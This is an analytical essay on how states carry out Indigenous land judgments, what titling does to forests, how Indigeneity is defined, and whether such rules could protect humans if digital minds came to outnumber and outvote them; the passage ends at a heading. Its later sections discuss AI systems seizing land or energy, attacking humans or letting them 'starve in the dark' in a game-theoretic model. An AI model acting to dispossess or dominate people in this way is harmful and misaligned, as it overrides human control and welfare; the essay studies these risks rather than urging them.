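States carry out land orders more slowly than compensation orders, mainly because more people can block them. A finance ministry can pay compensation by itself. To return a ranch, Paraguay needs a willing seller and enough money in the budget of its Indigenous affairs institute, or else a vote in Congress. It then needs a survey, a registered title and perhaps a road. The owner or an unsympathetic official can cause delay at each step.

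The Ogiek case is a warning against treating payments as automatic. Kenya may fear that paying would strengthen the community's claim to the land.

Claridge cites a 2024 study of the Inter-American Court by Pérez-Liñán and Atehortúa, which found that supervision raised compliance by about 3 per cent a year when it combined state reports, hearings and the participation of civil society groups. The gain is small in any one year, but land orders often stay open for ten years or more. The effect depended on the groups' participation, so a community without lawyers who can keep answering the state's reports gets much less out of winning.

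### What a title does to the forest

The tribunals in the Endorois and Batwa cases assumed that Indigenous ownership protects nature but had no comparison to support this. Researchers have since made such comparisons by following the same places before and after titling, or by looking at both sides of a boundary.

Allen Blackman and colleagues (2017), in *Titling indigenous communities protects forests in the Peruvian Amazon*, used satellite images to follow communities that received titles between 2002 and 2005. In the year of the title and the year after, clearing fell by more than three-quarters and less severe forest disturbance by about two-thirds. Because they compared each community with its own past, remoteness cannot explain the result. But two years is a short time, and loggers might return if they find that no one enforces the titles.

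Kathryn Baragwanath and Ella Bayi (2020), in *Collective property rights reduce deforestation in the Brazilian Amazon*, compared land just inside and just outside the borders of Indigenous territories. They found significantly less deforestation inside territories with full legal recognition, which in Brazil requires a presidential decree, but no such effect where the process was incomplete. If that holds elsewhere, a government that stops partway through titling, as several in these cases have, may get none of the environmental benefit.

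Ariel BenYishay and colleagues (2017), in *Indigenous land rights and deforestation*, found that formalising Indigenous lands in Brazil between 1995 and 2008 had no detectable effect on a satellite measure of vegetation. One likely reason for the different results is that land title can prevent clearing only where somebody was about to clear the forest. The methods also differ, and a general measure of vegetation can miss small clearings.

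Together, the studies support titling as a way to protect forest under pressure, though it does not work everywhere and the size of its effect is unpredictable. They also weaken Kenya's case for keeping the Ogiek out. Mongabay reported that the Mau lost 19 per cent of its tree cover between 2001 and 2022, while the state controlled the forest. That figure does not show who cut the trees or what the Ogiek would have done as owners. The Ogiek's own development programme says its members have planted more than 250,000 trees, with a survival rate above 80 per cent. This is encouraging, but it is evidence about tree planting, not about the effect of title.

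Titling does not reliably stop invasion either, as the Atlantic coast of Nicaragua shows. A title gives a community a much better case against invaders, but someone still has to remove them. In Paraguay, many communities rent land to ranchers and soya farmers, although the constitution forbids it, because they have few other ways to earn money. *The Elusive Promise of Indigenous Land Rights in Paraguay* reports that this often leaves the soil badly degraded and the community still poor. At least eight Indigenous communities in Paraguay were also violently evicted between May and November 2021, some from land they claimed but did not yet own.

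### What made governments act

Most of the partial successes involved pressure from within the country. The Sawhoyamaxa reoccupied their land seven years after winning their judgment, and Parliament expropriated it about a year later. ESCR-Net, a network of human rights groups, sent the president a letter in January 2014 and notes that the expropriation law followed. The occupation was probably more important, because refusing to expropriate the land would now have meant either evicting several hundred people who had won in an international court or leaving them there illegally.

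Reoccupying land is risky because communities that do it can face prosecution or violence, as the evictions of 2021 showed. It works best where the land is nearby and the community has stayed together. The Saramaka never left their territory, so they could not put pressure on Suriname in this way.

The judgments still helped the occupation by giving the community a legal answer to the charge of trespass and outside organisations a reason to support it. *The Elusive Promise of Indigenous Land Rights in Paraguay* credits the combination of community protest, legal help from NGOs and international attention, and says that UN reports alone changed little on the ground. Its writers took part in some of these campaigns and may overrate their effect, but the order of events in the Sawhoyamaxa case supports their account.

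Concern for its reputation can lead even an undemocratic government to act. Foreign protests in the 1970s over atrocities against the Aché, and pressure from activists at home, pushed Alfredo Stroessner's dictatorship towards the 1981 law that first allowed Indigenous communities in Paraguay to claim land. Kenya seems less sensitive to criticism of its treatment of the Ogiek, perhaps because protecting the Mau Forest also wins it approval abroad.

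Outside lenders can also help get judgments carried out because, unlike courts, they can withhold the next payment. The World Bank was funding the reform of Nicaragua's land administration when it pressed the government to pass a law on communal land, and Law 445 followed.

Funders can also discourage states from carrying out judgments. Mbenywe reports that carbon markets have made African forests more valuable, and that Indigenous communities fear new evictions as governments sell the carbon stored there. Kenya gains from keeping the forest in its own name if buyers do not ask who owns the trees, but it would gain from finishing the Ogiek's title if they paid only for carbon from land whose ownership was settled.

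## Who counts as Indigenous, and whether humanity could

A community can use most of these rulings only if a tribunal accepts that it is an Indigenous or tribal people, and governments often dispute this. Kenya told the African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights that the Endorois shared a language and names with the region's other Tugen clans, and that they had to prove they were a distinct people before they could make a case. Tribunals answer such objections with criteria that the ILO and UN experts developed between the 1950s and the 1990s. The same criteria can be used to ask whether humanity could one day claim this protection against digital minds.

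### Three attempts to say who is Indigenous

José Martínez Cobo, who studied discrimination against Indigenous populations for the UN, proposed a working definition of Indigenous peoples in 1986. Under it, they have a "historical continuity with pre-invasion and pre-colonial societies" on their territories, consider themselves distinct from the rest of society there, are not currently dominant, and are determined to pass on their land and identity to later generations.

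ILO Convention 169 gives Indigenous and tribal peoples the same rights but defines them separately in Article 1. Tribal peoples live in social, cultural and economic conditions that set them apart from the rest of the country, and at least partly under their own customs or under special laws. Indigenous peoples descend from those who lived in the country when it was conquered or colonised, or when the state acquired its present borders, and they have kept some or all of their own institutions. Because it mentions borders, the definition of Indigenous peoples can also cover those who came under the rule of neighbours rather than Europeans.

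Erica-Irene Daes, who chaired the UN Working Group on Indigenous Populations, reviewed efforts to define "Indigenous" and drew four factors from them. In *Standard-Setting Activities* (Daes 1996), she warned that the factors were only a guide and that each might be present to different degrees in different places.

| Criterion | Martínez Cobo | ILO 169, Indigenous peoples | Daes |
|---|---|---|---|
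| Earlier presence | Continuity with societies before invasion and colonisation | Descent from the inhabitants at conquest, colonisation or the setting of present borders | Priority in time in occupying and using a territory |
| Distinctiveness | Determination to pass on land, identity and institutions | Some or all of its own institutions | Voluntary continuation of a distinct culture |
| Self-identification | Considers itself distinct | A fundamental criterion | Required alongside recognition by other groups or the state |
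| Power | Not dominant at present | No condition | Experience of subjugation, dispossession or discrimination, past or present |

The definitions differ most on whether a people must lack power to count as Indigenous. Daes pointed out that the ILO never made oppression a condition. Under its 1957 convention, a tribal people that nobody had conquered had the same rights as a conquered one, so she concluded that the rights came from a people's history as a distinct society. She also thought that a group would still be Indigenous if respect for its rights ended its weak position.

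### Why the UN Declaration has no definition

Some governments wanted the UN Declaration to define Indigenous peoples. Bangladesh warned that letting groups identify themselves as Indigenous could be self-defeating, because other minorities might take over an agenda meant for Indigenous peoples. Most Indigenous representatives thought a definition unnecessary or harmful, though some from Asia wanted one to stop their governments from denying that they existed. Ribot Hatano, a member of the Working Group, asked how organisations could count 300 million Indigenous people without a criterion for who qualified.

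Several delegations wanted to limit the term "Indigenous" to peoples dispossessed by overseas settlers, mostly in the Americas and Oceania. Daes objected that this would treat long-distance aggression differently from short-distance aggression, and that nobody could say where the cut-off lay. She blamed the confusion about the term mainly on governments that wanted to restrict it.

According to Kingsbury's *Indigenous Peoples* (2016), the drafters of the Declaration deliberately left out the ILO's wording. The Declaration instead follows three principles also found in the ILO convention: a group's view of itself is fundamental; a state cannot change the law that applies to a group by refusing to recognise the group; and, within limits, the group decides who its members are.

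Benedict Kingsbury, an international lawyer, had already defended this kind of flexibility. In *"Indigenous Peoples" in International Law* (1998), he contrasted it with the "positivist" approach of using a precise definition to settle exactly who has a right. He argued that any single worldwide definition would leave out many groups that need protection or include many that do not. For example, a definition based on European settlement would exclude much of Asia, while one that covered everybody whose ancestors came from the country would include most of the people who govern it.

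Kingsbury preferred to let practice refine the criteria. In his 2016 account, he added that open-ended criteria can accommodate both people's changing, overlapping identities and land claims, which assume a group that lasts over time.

A flexible standard gives more discretion to whoever applies it, which may be the government that wants the land. Daes recognised this and wanted a fair-minded body to decide. The Working Group relied on Indigenous organisations to point out people who were claiming the status improperly, which she thought had worked well. That check depends on established groups being able to recognise a false claim, so it would be much weaker for a kind of claimant that nobody had met before.

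### How tribunals loosened priority in time

Suriname denied that the Saramaka were a tribal community with collective land rights. The Inter-American Court of Human Rights accepted that the Saramaka, like the people of Moiwana, were not indigenous to the region, and then looked at how they live. Their twelve clans trace membership through the mother's line, regulate themselves partly by their own customs, and recognise local captains and a paramount leader, the gaa'man.

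The Saramaka's tie to the forest comes from their ancestors' escape from slavery. Head Captain Wazen Eduards testified that those who fled carried nothing with them and learned in the forest what they could eat. The land therefore became ancestral through how they lived there after they arrived. The Court relied on this tie and on the clans' self-government when it extended its rulings on Indigenous property to the Saramaka.

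The African Commission went further. Its experts had adopted Daes's factors but left out the words "priority in time", so a people needs only to occupy and use a specific territory. In a footnote to its Endorois decision, the Commission called the idea of a first occupant "slightly controversial" and not always relevant to Africa.

The Endorois case therefore depended on whether the community was distinct. Kenya argued that some members had joined "modern society" and that the community was no different from other Tugen. The Commission cited the Saramaka judgment, in which the Inter-American Court had accepted that a people existed even though some members lived differently. The Commission found that the Endorois saw themselves as a people with a common history, culture and religion, and that they held rights such as property in a distinctly collective way. It also left the Endorois to decide,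 under their own customs, who could assert communal rights.

The Commission's result is convincing, but its reasoning is thin. It said it was satisfied "from all the evidence" without describing how the other Tugen clans held their land, so its comparison is hard to check. When the African Court ruled for the Ogiek in 2017, it again treated priority in time as relevant, though only as one factor.

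### First occupancy and prior occupancy

Waldron (2003), in *Indigeneity? First Peoples and Last Occupancy*, distinguishes two meanings of being there "first". First occupancy gives land to the people who took it when it was empty, because they dispossessed nobody. Prior occupancy protects whoever was living there when newcomers came, however they got the land, because people need stability and peace.

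The Chatham Islands, east of New Zealand, show how first occupancy differs from prior occupancy. The Moriori had lived there alone for centuries when Ngāti Mutunga, a Māori people from the mainland, invaded in 1835 and killed or enslaved them. Britain annexed the islands in 1842. The land belonged to the Moriori under first occupancy, but under prior occupancy the British should have respected the invaders' possession. Waldron adds that prior occupancy must give way to stronger reasons, and gives slavery as an example.

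He thinks both principles fail as grounds for returning land. First occupancy requires research into who first settled each place, and it disqualifies any group that won its territory in war. It also lets the first arrivals shut out people who have nowhere else to go. Quoting Kingsbury, he warns that in India a rule favouring the original occupants could encourage attacks on anyone whom a local majority considers a migrant.

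Under the principle of prior occupancy, the colonisers were wrong to overturn a settled order. But their descendants now have a settled order too, and Waldron argues that the same principle protects it.

The objection to prior occupancy is weaker against recent takings. Waldron accepts that it may not hold when little time separates the wrong from the claim. The Awas Tingni community still lived on its land, and the Endorois and the Ogiek faced eviction within living memory. His objection is stronger in the Paraguayan Chaco, where the takings date from the nineteenth century. But some of the Sawhoyamaxa still used the ranches in secret, so it is doubtful that the new ownership was ever fully settled.

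Other critics deny that Indigenous claims need either principle. Waldron quotes the political theorists Duncan Ivison, Paul Patton and Will Sanders, who argue that these claims are to a particular share of resources, which a general theory of fair distribution misses. He also quotes the Canadian philosopher James Tully, who says the claims do not derive from any universal principle. Waldron replies that no claim justifies itself. That is a fair answer to Tully, because a judge who takes a ranch from its owner has to give a reason the owner could understand.

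A community's continuing dependence on its land gives the tribunals such a reason. Waldron deliberately left this out of his lecture, though he accepted that wanting to preserve a culture in its original habitat may distinguish Indigenous claims from those of immigrants.

### Would humanity qualify?

Daes, Kingsbury and Waldron wrote about human groups, so applying their criteria to humanity as a whole goes beyond their arguments. If digital minds one day far outnumbered humans and controlled the parliaments and companies that decide who gets land and energy, could humanity claim to be an Indigenous people?

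First occupancy is a poor basis for humanity's claim, even though humans were plainly here first. Latecomers who need resources to exist can object that the first arrivals left them nothing. Humans would also have created these latecomers, and parents cannot refuse a child a room because they moved into the house first.

Prior occupancy would serve humans better, because it protects existing homes and farms. Much of the world's land has been taken by force, and this principle does not require present holders to show that their title has a peaceful origin. Its weakness is the one Waldron identified. If humans lost their land and digital minds held it for a century, prior occupancy would start to protect the digital minds.

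Most humans already meet one part of Convention 169's definition, since they descend from people who lived in a country when it acquired its borders. Distinctiveness is harder to establish, because human institutions run the state and so are not separate from it. These institutions would become distinct only if digital minds replaced them at the centre of government and humans kept their own courts and councils.

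Humanity is also not one people. It has no shared customs about land and no body that could consent to a data centre on everyone's behalf. A claim based on biology alone would come close to relying on race, which Daes rejected as a criterion in law and science. Humans could instead base a claim on a way of life built around growing food, raising children and burying the dead, although they do these things in very different ways.

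Humans might still begin to identify as one people once they had to deal with a powerful group of outsiders. Waldron notes that the tribes of New Zealand shared a language and some culture but did not think of themselves as one people before Europeans arrived. A digital government could refuse to recognise them, but under the Declaration's principles its refusal would not settle their status. The refusal could still decide the outcome if that government also appointed the judges.

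Subjugation is the criterion that humanity fits worst, because nobody has conquered humans and they control every state. If digital minds came to dominate humans, they could not avoid the criterion by replying that they were never foreign invaders, since Daes's objection to a cut-off distance implies that domination counts wherever it comes from. But humans could meet the criterion only after losing control, and by then somebody else might control the law. Kenya's treatment of the Ogiek also shows how little a judgment can achieve when the government does not want to obey it.

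Humans might qualify as a minority sooner than as Indigenous. Francesco Capotorti, who studied minorities for the UN, defined a minority as a group that is smaller than the rest of the population and not dominant. Daes notes that Asbjørn Eide, in a later UN study, dropped the requirement that the group not be dominant and relied on size and distinctiveness. By Eide's test, humans could become a minority as soon as digital minds with legal standing outnumbered them, even if humans still held office.

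### Digital minds as the non-dominant group

For now, the criteria concerning power would fit digital minds better than humanity. If any digital minds existed today, humans would own them, put them to work and be able to delete them. Convention 169 also has wording that might fit them, because a tribal people's status may depend on "special laws or regulations". Daes observed that a state can make a people tribal without its consent by imposing such a status.

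The Saramaka are the closest precedent for digital minds. Their ancestors did not choose to come to Suriname and could not claim to have been there first. They won their case because they had built a society with its own rules in a particular forest. Digital minds would lack that tie to a place if their owners could copy them to another building overnight. The African Commission found that all the criteria for Indigenous peoples involve an unambiguous relationship to a distinct territory. Without one, digital minds might have a strong claim to better treatment or freedom, but not to land as an Indigenous or tribal people.

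Self-identification by digital minds would also be much easier to manufacture. A company could train a million copies of a system to describe themselves as a people, and their agreement would add almost nothing to the evidence from one copy. The ILO treats self-identification as fundamental because it protects real communities from officials who deny their existence. It was not meant to show that there is anyone to protect, so that would have to be established separately for digital minds.

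The balance of power between humans and digital minds could also reverse. Daes's list counts an experience of subjugation "whether or not these conditions persist", and she would not withdraw the status from a group that had gained power. Those rules suit a people that has just won back its land and might lose it again. Applied to digital minds, they could let a group that humans once exploited keep its special protection after it came to dominate humans.

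### Which criteria do the protective work

Tribunals could drop first arrival as a condition without losing much. The Saramaka won their case without being the first to arrive, and the condition invites the disputes about ancient history that Waldron and Kingsbury fear. Tribunals don't need to require past conquest either, since the ILO gives the same rights to peoples who were never conquered. A history of conquest still matters for restitution, because a tribunal has to know who took the land and from whom.

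Most of the protection comes from showing that a community holds particular land under its own rules and depends on it. That is why an outsider's offer of money or a different place may not be enough. Showing this also identifies someone who can give or refuse consent.

By this standard, humanity as a whole is the wrong claimant. A fishing town or a farming valley with its own council would have a much better case. But most people have no such tie to a particular piece of land. Someone who rents a flat in a large city needs food, heat and shelter, and would get little from a rule designed for communal territories.

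A group's present non-dominance justifies stricter review of a taking, because a group that others can always outvote cannot protect itself through the legislature and needs judges to do it. Judges should look at who holds power when the decision is made, since a group that was weak in the past may no longer be. Non-dominance should not decide whether a group owns its land, because a people would then lose rights by becoming stronger.

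Humans would have to write such a rule while they still control the law. If it protected only humans, it would be a privilege a dominant group had granted itself, and digital minds would have good reason to repeal it later. A rule that protected any morally significant group that lacks control over the decision would be easier to defend, but it might oblige humans to protect digital minds first.

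## Whether these rules could protect a human minority against digital claimants

A rule that protects any group without control over the decision would matter most to humans if digital minds had both enough votes to decide and a good moral claim to the land. *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2020) explains how digital minds could come to have such a claim. Nobody seems to have published an analysis of how Indigenous land law would treat it, so any comparison has to start from the cases.

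### Why digital minds could gain more from the same resources

Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom, who wrote the paper at Oxford University, call a being a super-beneficiary if it is "superhumanly efficient at deriving well-being from resources". The idea goes back to the philosopher Robert Nozick, who in 1974 imagined a "utility monster" that gains more from any sacrifice than other people lose by making it. Utilitarians, who judge acts by the total well-being they produce, would apparently have to feed everybody to the monster, and Nozick thought this embarrassed their theory. Shulman and Bostrom argue that engineers could build minds like this in several ways:

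- Copying: a company can copy a program as fast as it can pay for computers, so digital minds could outnumber humans within a fraction of a lifetime.
- Low living costs: a digital mind needs no house, transport or medicine. If the energy that keeps one human alive for a month could run ten digital minds for a year, it would buy 120 times as much life.
- Speed: computer chips work far faster than nerves, so a mind might live through thousands of years of experience in one calendar year.
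- Stronger pleasures: a few moments in a fire can cost an animal all its future offspring, and no single meal matters nearly as much. Evolution has therefore probably made the worst human pains more intense than the best pleasures, but a designer could make a mind's pleasures just as intense.
- Easy wishes: if well-being means getting what one wants, a designer could build a mind that wants only that at least fourteen stars exist.

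The argument is hard to reject because different theories of well-being support different routes to it. Someone who dismisses the wish about stars as silly still has to answer the point about engineered pleasures, and someone who doubts that anyone can measure pleasure still has to answer the points about copying and low living costs. But Shulman and Bostrom assume, without trying to prove, that a suitably built computer could have moral status.

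People who are not utilitarians face the problem too. Suppose a government pays an equal basic income to everyone, including digital minds. As digital minds multiply, the payment falls until a human cannot live on it. If the government instead spends the money where it does the most good, it buys a year of life for a digital mind rather than a day for a human. If digital minds can vote, they can also rewrite the rules on tax and property.

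The productive-use argument based on greater welfare would be much stronger for digital minds than it was for most colonists, because digital minds would stop running without electricity.

### One ten-thousandth for humans

Shulman and Bostrom compare giving all resources to humans, giving them all to super-beneficiaries, and giving super-beneficiaries 99.99 per cent and humans 0.01 per cent. Someone who cares only about total well-being would find the split almost as good as giving super-beneficiaries everything. Shulman and Bostrom guess that ordinary humans might find it more than 90 per cent as good as keeping everything, because digital minds would make the world so much richer.

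Both sides therefore have a reason to agree on the split before they know who will end up in charge. If each had an even chance of getting everything or nothing, each could expect about half of what it wants, whereas the split gives each at least 90 per cent.

Keeping 0.01 per cent of all wealth is a good bargain for humans only if enormous growth comes with it. If total wealth were a million times today's, that share would be worth a hundred times everything that exists now. If wealth had grown only a hundredfold, it would be worth one per cent of today's total. The split would look very different if applied to land. The same share of the earth's land surface is about 15,000 square kilometres, slightly more than Northern Ireland, or less than two square metres for each person alive.

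Shulman and Bostrom were dividing resources in general, so it would be unfair to read their proposal as one for dividing particular pieces of land. But a share of the world's wealth can't replace a particular place. The Xákmok Kásek community's case depended on that difference, because Paraguay thought that any land in the same region would do.

### How many claimants, and how soon

Caviola and Saad surveyed 67 experts in early 2025, including AI researchers, philosophers and professional forecasters, for *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025). They counted as digital minds only computer systems with subjective experience and at least roughly a human's capacity for welfare. The median estimates were a 20 per cent chance that such a mind would exist by 2030 and a 50 per cent chance by 2050. If the first appeared by 2040, the experts expected digital minds to match the combined welfare capacity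 of a billion humans within five years.

Caviola and Saad asked respondents what share of digital welfare would belong to super-beneficiaries ten years after the first digital mind. These are minds with more than 1,000 times a human's capacity for welfare. The most common answer was zero and the median was 7.5 per cent. In the first decade, then, the number of claimants looks like a bigger problem than how much each one gains.

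These figures are guesses, and Caviola and Saad warn that their sample probably contained too many people who consider digital minds likely or important.

The experts also expected companies to produce most digital minds, and public support for full civil rights for them to stay limited for the first ten years. The earliest claims may therefore come from companies that own the minds and want a site for a data centre. Communities already face such requests, even when digital welfare is not an issue. Mongabay's *Indigenous advocates push for rights protections around AI data centers* (2026) reports that advocates at a UN meeting called for AI development that respects Indigenous rights, and that many people worried about their land and water. Some thought data centres could bring opportunities if developers respected free, prior and informed consent.

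### What happens when a judge weighs the numbers

Suppose 10,000 people farm a valley of 10,000 hectares, and digital minds ask for it as a solar site. Panels there might supply one gigawatt on average. If a digital mind needs 20 watts, about as much as a human brain, the valley could power 50 million of them.

A judge who simply weighs the two sides would allow the taking when

n × b > w × m × h

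Here n is the number of claimants, b is what each claimant gains, m is the number of holders, h is what each holder loses, and w is the extra weight the law gives to the holders.

If gains and losses are measured in years of good life, then in the worst case, where the farmers lose everything, the claimants gain 50 million years of life each year and the farmers lose 10,000. The taking goes ahead unless w is at least 5,000. If the farmers could move and keep four-fifths of their well-being, w would have to be at least 25,000. The Inter-American Court requires a public goal to "clearly outweigh" the right that it limits, but that phrase is hard to read as requiring a ratio of five thousand to one.

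A higher weight w on the farmers' losses protects them less than it seems to. In the worst case, where each farmer loses as much as each claimant gains, the claimants win once their number exceeds w × 10,000.

| Extra weight for the farmers (w) | Claimants needed to win | Doublings needed, starting from 10,000 claimants |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | More than 1 million | 7 |
| 10,000 | More than 100 million | 14 |
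| 1,000,000 | More than 10 billion | 20 |

Enough claimants would overcome any fixed weight. If the number of claimants doubled every month, raising the weight from 100 to a million would protect the farmers for only thirteen more months.

However, only minds that would gain from this valley count, and its power supply limits their number. If each mind used 20 watts, a weight of 10,000 would save the farmers, but it would no longer be enough once engineers built minds that needed less than 10 watts. A judge could also refuse to add up tiny gains, such as an extra second of life for each of a trillion minds, but that would not help the farmers if each claimant's existence depended on the valley.

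Judges must also check that a taking is necessary before they weigh the competing interests, and this would protect the farmers quite well at first. Digital minds do not need farmland, and some of the experts in Caviola and Saad's survey thought that they might run in the oceans or in space. The claimants would have to show that no desert site would meet their needs. This protection would weaken as digital minds multiplied and filled the other sites.

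Some philosophers would still weigh the groups' gains against each other, but give less weight to further gains the better off a group already is. Suppose that digital minds get 10,000 times as much well-being as humans from the same resources, and that the rule adds up the square roots of each group's total well-being. The best division then gives humans about 0.01 per cent of the resources, the same share as in Shulman and Bostrom's compromise. Humans would always keep some share under this rule, but it would shrink as digital minds became more efficient.

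### Rules that leave the number out

A floor is a level of loss that no benefit to others can justify, so a judge looks only at what the holders would have left. If the taking would end the farmers' life as a community, it is unlawful whether 50 million or 50 billion digital minds want the valley. The number of claimants makes no difference under a consent rule either, because they cannot outvote a refusal. Most of the tests in the land cases combine these methods.

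| Rule | How it works | Do more claimants help the taker? |
|---|---|---|
| Four-part test (Paraguayan cases) | Weighing, after a check that the taking is necessary | Yes |
| Higher threshold for Indigenous land (Endorois) | Weighing with extra weight for the holders, and a ban on making the right illusory | Yes, until the right becomes illusory |
| Infringement of Aboriginal title (Canada) | Weighing, with a floor that protects future generations | Yes, above the floor |
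| Survival as a people (Saramaka) | Floor | No |
| Denial of culture (Article 27) | Floor | No, unless another basic right conflicts |
| Relocation (UN Declaration) and the largest projects (Saramaka) | Consent | No |

The table omits duties to consult because they do not stop a taking. Staley makes this criticism of Convention 169 in the *Hastings Law Journal*. Humans who could only comment on a digital majority's plans would likewise be unable to stop them.

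The Awas Tingni rule on title is the easiest to extend to a human minority. Under it, a government run by digital minds could not end human ownership by replacing the land register. But the rule would not protect a tenant in a city flat, who possesses no land.

A rule protecting a group's survival as a people would protect the farmers, because they share a life on their land, but it would do little for the tenant. The closest thing tenants have to a guaranteed minimum is the right to life as the Inter-American Court read it in the Paraguayan cases, which covers water, food and medical care for people without land. The African Court reads the right more narrowly, so humans who wanted this minimum would be wise to write it into law.

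The consent rule is harder to apply to humanity as a whole, since nobody can refuse on its behalf. Individual owners can also choose to sell, so rich digital buyers could acquire most of the world's farmland plot by plot, as settlers did with much tribal land after allotment, without taking any of it unlawfully. Food might then become too expensive for people who had never owned farmland.

Argentina had to give the Lhaka Honhat communities a single undivided title, which makes it harder to sell the land piece by piece. Canada goes further by letting an Indigenous people transfer its title only to the Crown, though this lowers the price the people can get for the land.

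A floor protects nothing above it, and most people in rich countries live far above any floor a court would be likely to set. So they could lose a great deal before a judge stopped the taking.

### If digital minds have a floor too

Judges can disregard the number of digital claimants only if those claimants have no guaranteed minimum of protection themselves. If digital minds that are already running have a right to go on existing, then deleting 50 million of them would also breach a guaranteed minimum, and a judge would have to choose which group to protect. The Fosen judgment leaves room for that choice through its exception for conflicts between basic rights, and once judges balance those rights, the number of claimants matters again.

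Humans could try to prevent the conflict by regulating when new minds may be created. Shulman and Bostrom ask what would happen if people could make a baby every few minutes by pouring garden debris into a reactor. They think societies would limit this, perhaps with permits or by making parents post a bond to cover each child's needs. A similar rule could require a company to secure electricity before it copied a mind. Salib and Goldstein go further in *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026). They would give AIs no right to reproduce, because copying is so easy that AIs could quickly outnumber humans many times over.

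If someone breaks the rule and makes 50 million copies, the copies have done nothing wrong. As long as the maker can pay, a court could order them to cover the copies' electricity, much as the Inter-American Court ordered Paraguay to support the families at the roadside. The copies would still gain no claim to the valley, on the same principle that a state may not benefit from settling people on disputed land.

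The two floors may also require different things. People need food and water every day, but a digital mind might be able to wait in storage and resume later. If so, a ban on erasing stored minds would protect the claimants while the farmers kept their valley. But it is unclear whether a long pause would harm a digital mind, which might wake to find its friends and work gone.

### Is it discrimination to protect humans first?

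Shulman and Bostrom ask whether a special privilege for humans would resemble a doctrine of racial supremacy. They suggest testing any arrangement against two principles of non-discrimination. Under these principles, two beings that function in the same way and have the same conscious experience have the same moral status, whatever they are made of and however they came into existence. A law that favored the farmers because they are biological would fail this test.

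A minimum protection could be worded neutrally. For example, a law could forbid any taking that destroyed a community's life on land it depends on. This would protect a farming valley today and a settled digital community later, if one came to depend on a place. The rule would help humans more often only because humans are harder to move. The African Commission gave a similar answer in the Endorois case, when Kenya argued that special treatment for the Endorois could be seen as discriminatory.

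Shulman and Bostrom add that many people already accept protecting minorities whose needs are expensive, such as elderly people, disabled people, white rhinos and the British royal family.

The hardest case for this reply is a digital copy of a human brain, which might remember a childhood in the valley and want to return, if only through cameras. The community would have to decide by its own customs under a neutral rule whether the copy was a member, as the Endorois could decide who belonged to their community.

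Other writers disagree about whether humans deserve this much protection. *Sacrificing Humans for Insects and AI* reviews three books that ask for more moral concern for animals and AI, and suggests that their arguments may support "a more radical deprioritization of humanity" than their authors accept. AI Frontiers' *Suicidal Compassion* (2026) warns that utilitarians at AI companies might risk human extinction for the sake of blissful AIs. Both sides might accept a low floor, because someone who wanted to maximise total well-being would give up only a tiny fraction of it.

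### Consent that runs both ways

Digital minds could invoke consent too. *Against Coercion* (2026) argues that AI systems which count as natural agents must have a right against any interference without their consent, whether by humans or other AIs. If so, humans would need the consent of existing digital minds to retrain them to respect the farmers' title.

Shulman and Bostrom consider building new minds that already support human property rights, and ask whether it is wrong to engineer their agreement. Such agreement would hardly count as consent under the standards of free, prior and informed consent. A mind designed to agree has even less chance to refuse than the people of Sarayaku who had to sign CGC's list to see a doctor. Shulman and Bostrom reply that programmers have to give a new mind some preferences, so there is no neutral starting point to respect. This reply is persuasive for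 creating new minds, but not for retraining existing ones.

*AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (2026) takes a firmer line, arguing that whatever rights AIs receive, humans will keep an absolute right to have their states protect them from AI harms. This right would plainly cover an attack, but much less clearly a digital buyer who lawfully outbid every farmer for a river.

### Past wrongs and unequal property

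Part of the case for Indigenous rights rests on past wrongs, and humans could not use that part against digital minds, which have taken nothing from them. But past wrongs matter mainly for restitution. Neither Awas Tingni nor the Fosen herders had to prove a past theft, and the human farmers would not have to either.

Past wrongs could even strengthen the digital claimants' case. Shulman and Bostrom expect that owners might routinely erase obsolete minds and replace them with better ones, creating enormous numbers of short lives. Survivors might have a strong claim to compensation. But in the Paraguayan cases, the state that committed the old wrong had to bear its cost, rather than the current landholders. By the same reasoning, the companies that erased the minds should pay the compensation, rather than farmers who never owned any.

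Inequality in human property raises a more awkward objection. A law that froze present ownership would protect a billionaire's ranches along with the valley and give nothing to people who own nothing. Much of the land also came to its present owners through takings like those condemned in these cases. Digital minds that needed electricity to survive could fairly ask why they should respect this distribution.

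A guaranteed minimum of land is a better answer to digital claimants than a general right to property, because it protects what people need and leaves the rest open to tax or purchase. If digital minds needed human land, the state could start with whoever had the most to spare. Argentina's duty to help the settlers in the Lhaka Honhat case find other land is a precedent for this.

### Trade as a reason to keep the peace

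Minimum rights protect a minority only if the majority obeys the courts, and Kenya's treatment of the Ogiek shows how long a government can avoid obeying them. Peter Salib, a law professor, and Simon Goldstein, a philosopher, look for a reason AIs might leave humans alone out of self-interest. In their model, humans and AIs can each attack the other or ignore it.

If the two sides ignore each other, each gets 3,000. If only one attacks, it gets 5,000 and the other gets nothing. If both attack, each gets 1,000. Each side gets more by attacking, whatever the other does, so both attack, although both would have been better off at peace.

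A treaty would not help, because the winner of a war would leave no court to enforce it. Salib and Goldstein would instead give AIs the right to make contracts, own property and sue for damages, so that both sides could make many small trades. In their example, each trade is worth 3 to each side, so after 1,667 trades each side has earned more than the 5,000 it could have won by attacking.

Salib and Goldstein say that giving less weight to later gains would generally just mean that more trades were needed for trading to be worth more than attacking. That is true only if the discount is small. Suppose there is a one-in-a-thousand chance after each trade that trading will end for good. The expected value of all the trades is then 3,000, which is less than the value of attacking. Even without any discount, mutual attack remains possible if each side expects the other to strike. Salib and Goldstein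 think legal rights could help by signalling that humans intend to cooperate.

The model fits a dispute over land or energy badly. Salib and Goldstein accept that trade in resources protects humans only until the resources have changed hands. After that, protection depends on AIs still having a reason to hire humans, which they might have even if they did every job better. Salib and Goldstein compare this to a lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour and could prepare her own tax return in half an hour, but does better to pay an accountant $300. Similarly, an AI short of computer chips might pay humans to maintain its servers.

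But if AIs are short of energy, human workers use up energy the AIs need. Salib and Goldstein concede that AIs would then have a strong incentive to seize the world's power supply and "let humans starve in the dark". The claimants in the valley are in this position, since they want the valley for electricity.

In an online discussion of Salib and Goldstein's *AI Rights for Human Safety*, a reader asked whether capable AIs with property rights would soon own everything. One of the two replied that the key questions were whether humans kept an absolute or a comparative advantage in producing some goods. Salib and Goldstein would also make AI property rights conditional on AIs not using their wealth to become more dangerous to humans. This condition might stop an AI from buying weapons, but probably not from buying farms.

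*Some economics of artificial super intelligence* (Thompson, 2025) finds in a simple model that even a greedy superintelligence would refrain from "full predation" under surprisingly weak conditions. But humans might survive and still lose nearly all their land. A superintelligence that wants to keep taking part of what humans produce has a reason to leave them enough to keep producing, but that gives it no reason to leave them a territory of their own.

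### What the American Indian case shows about secure property

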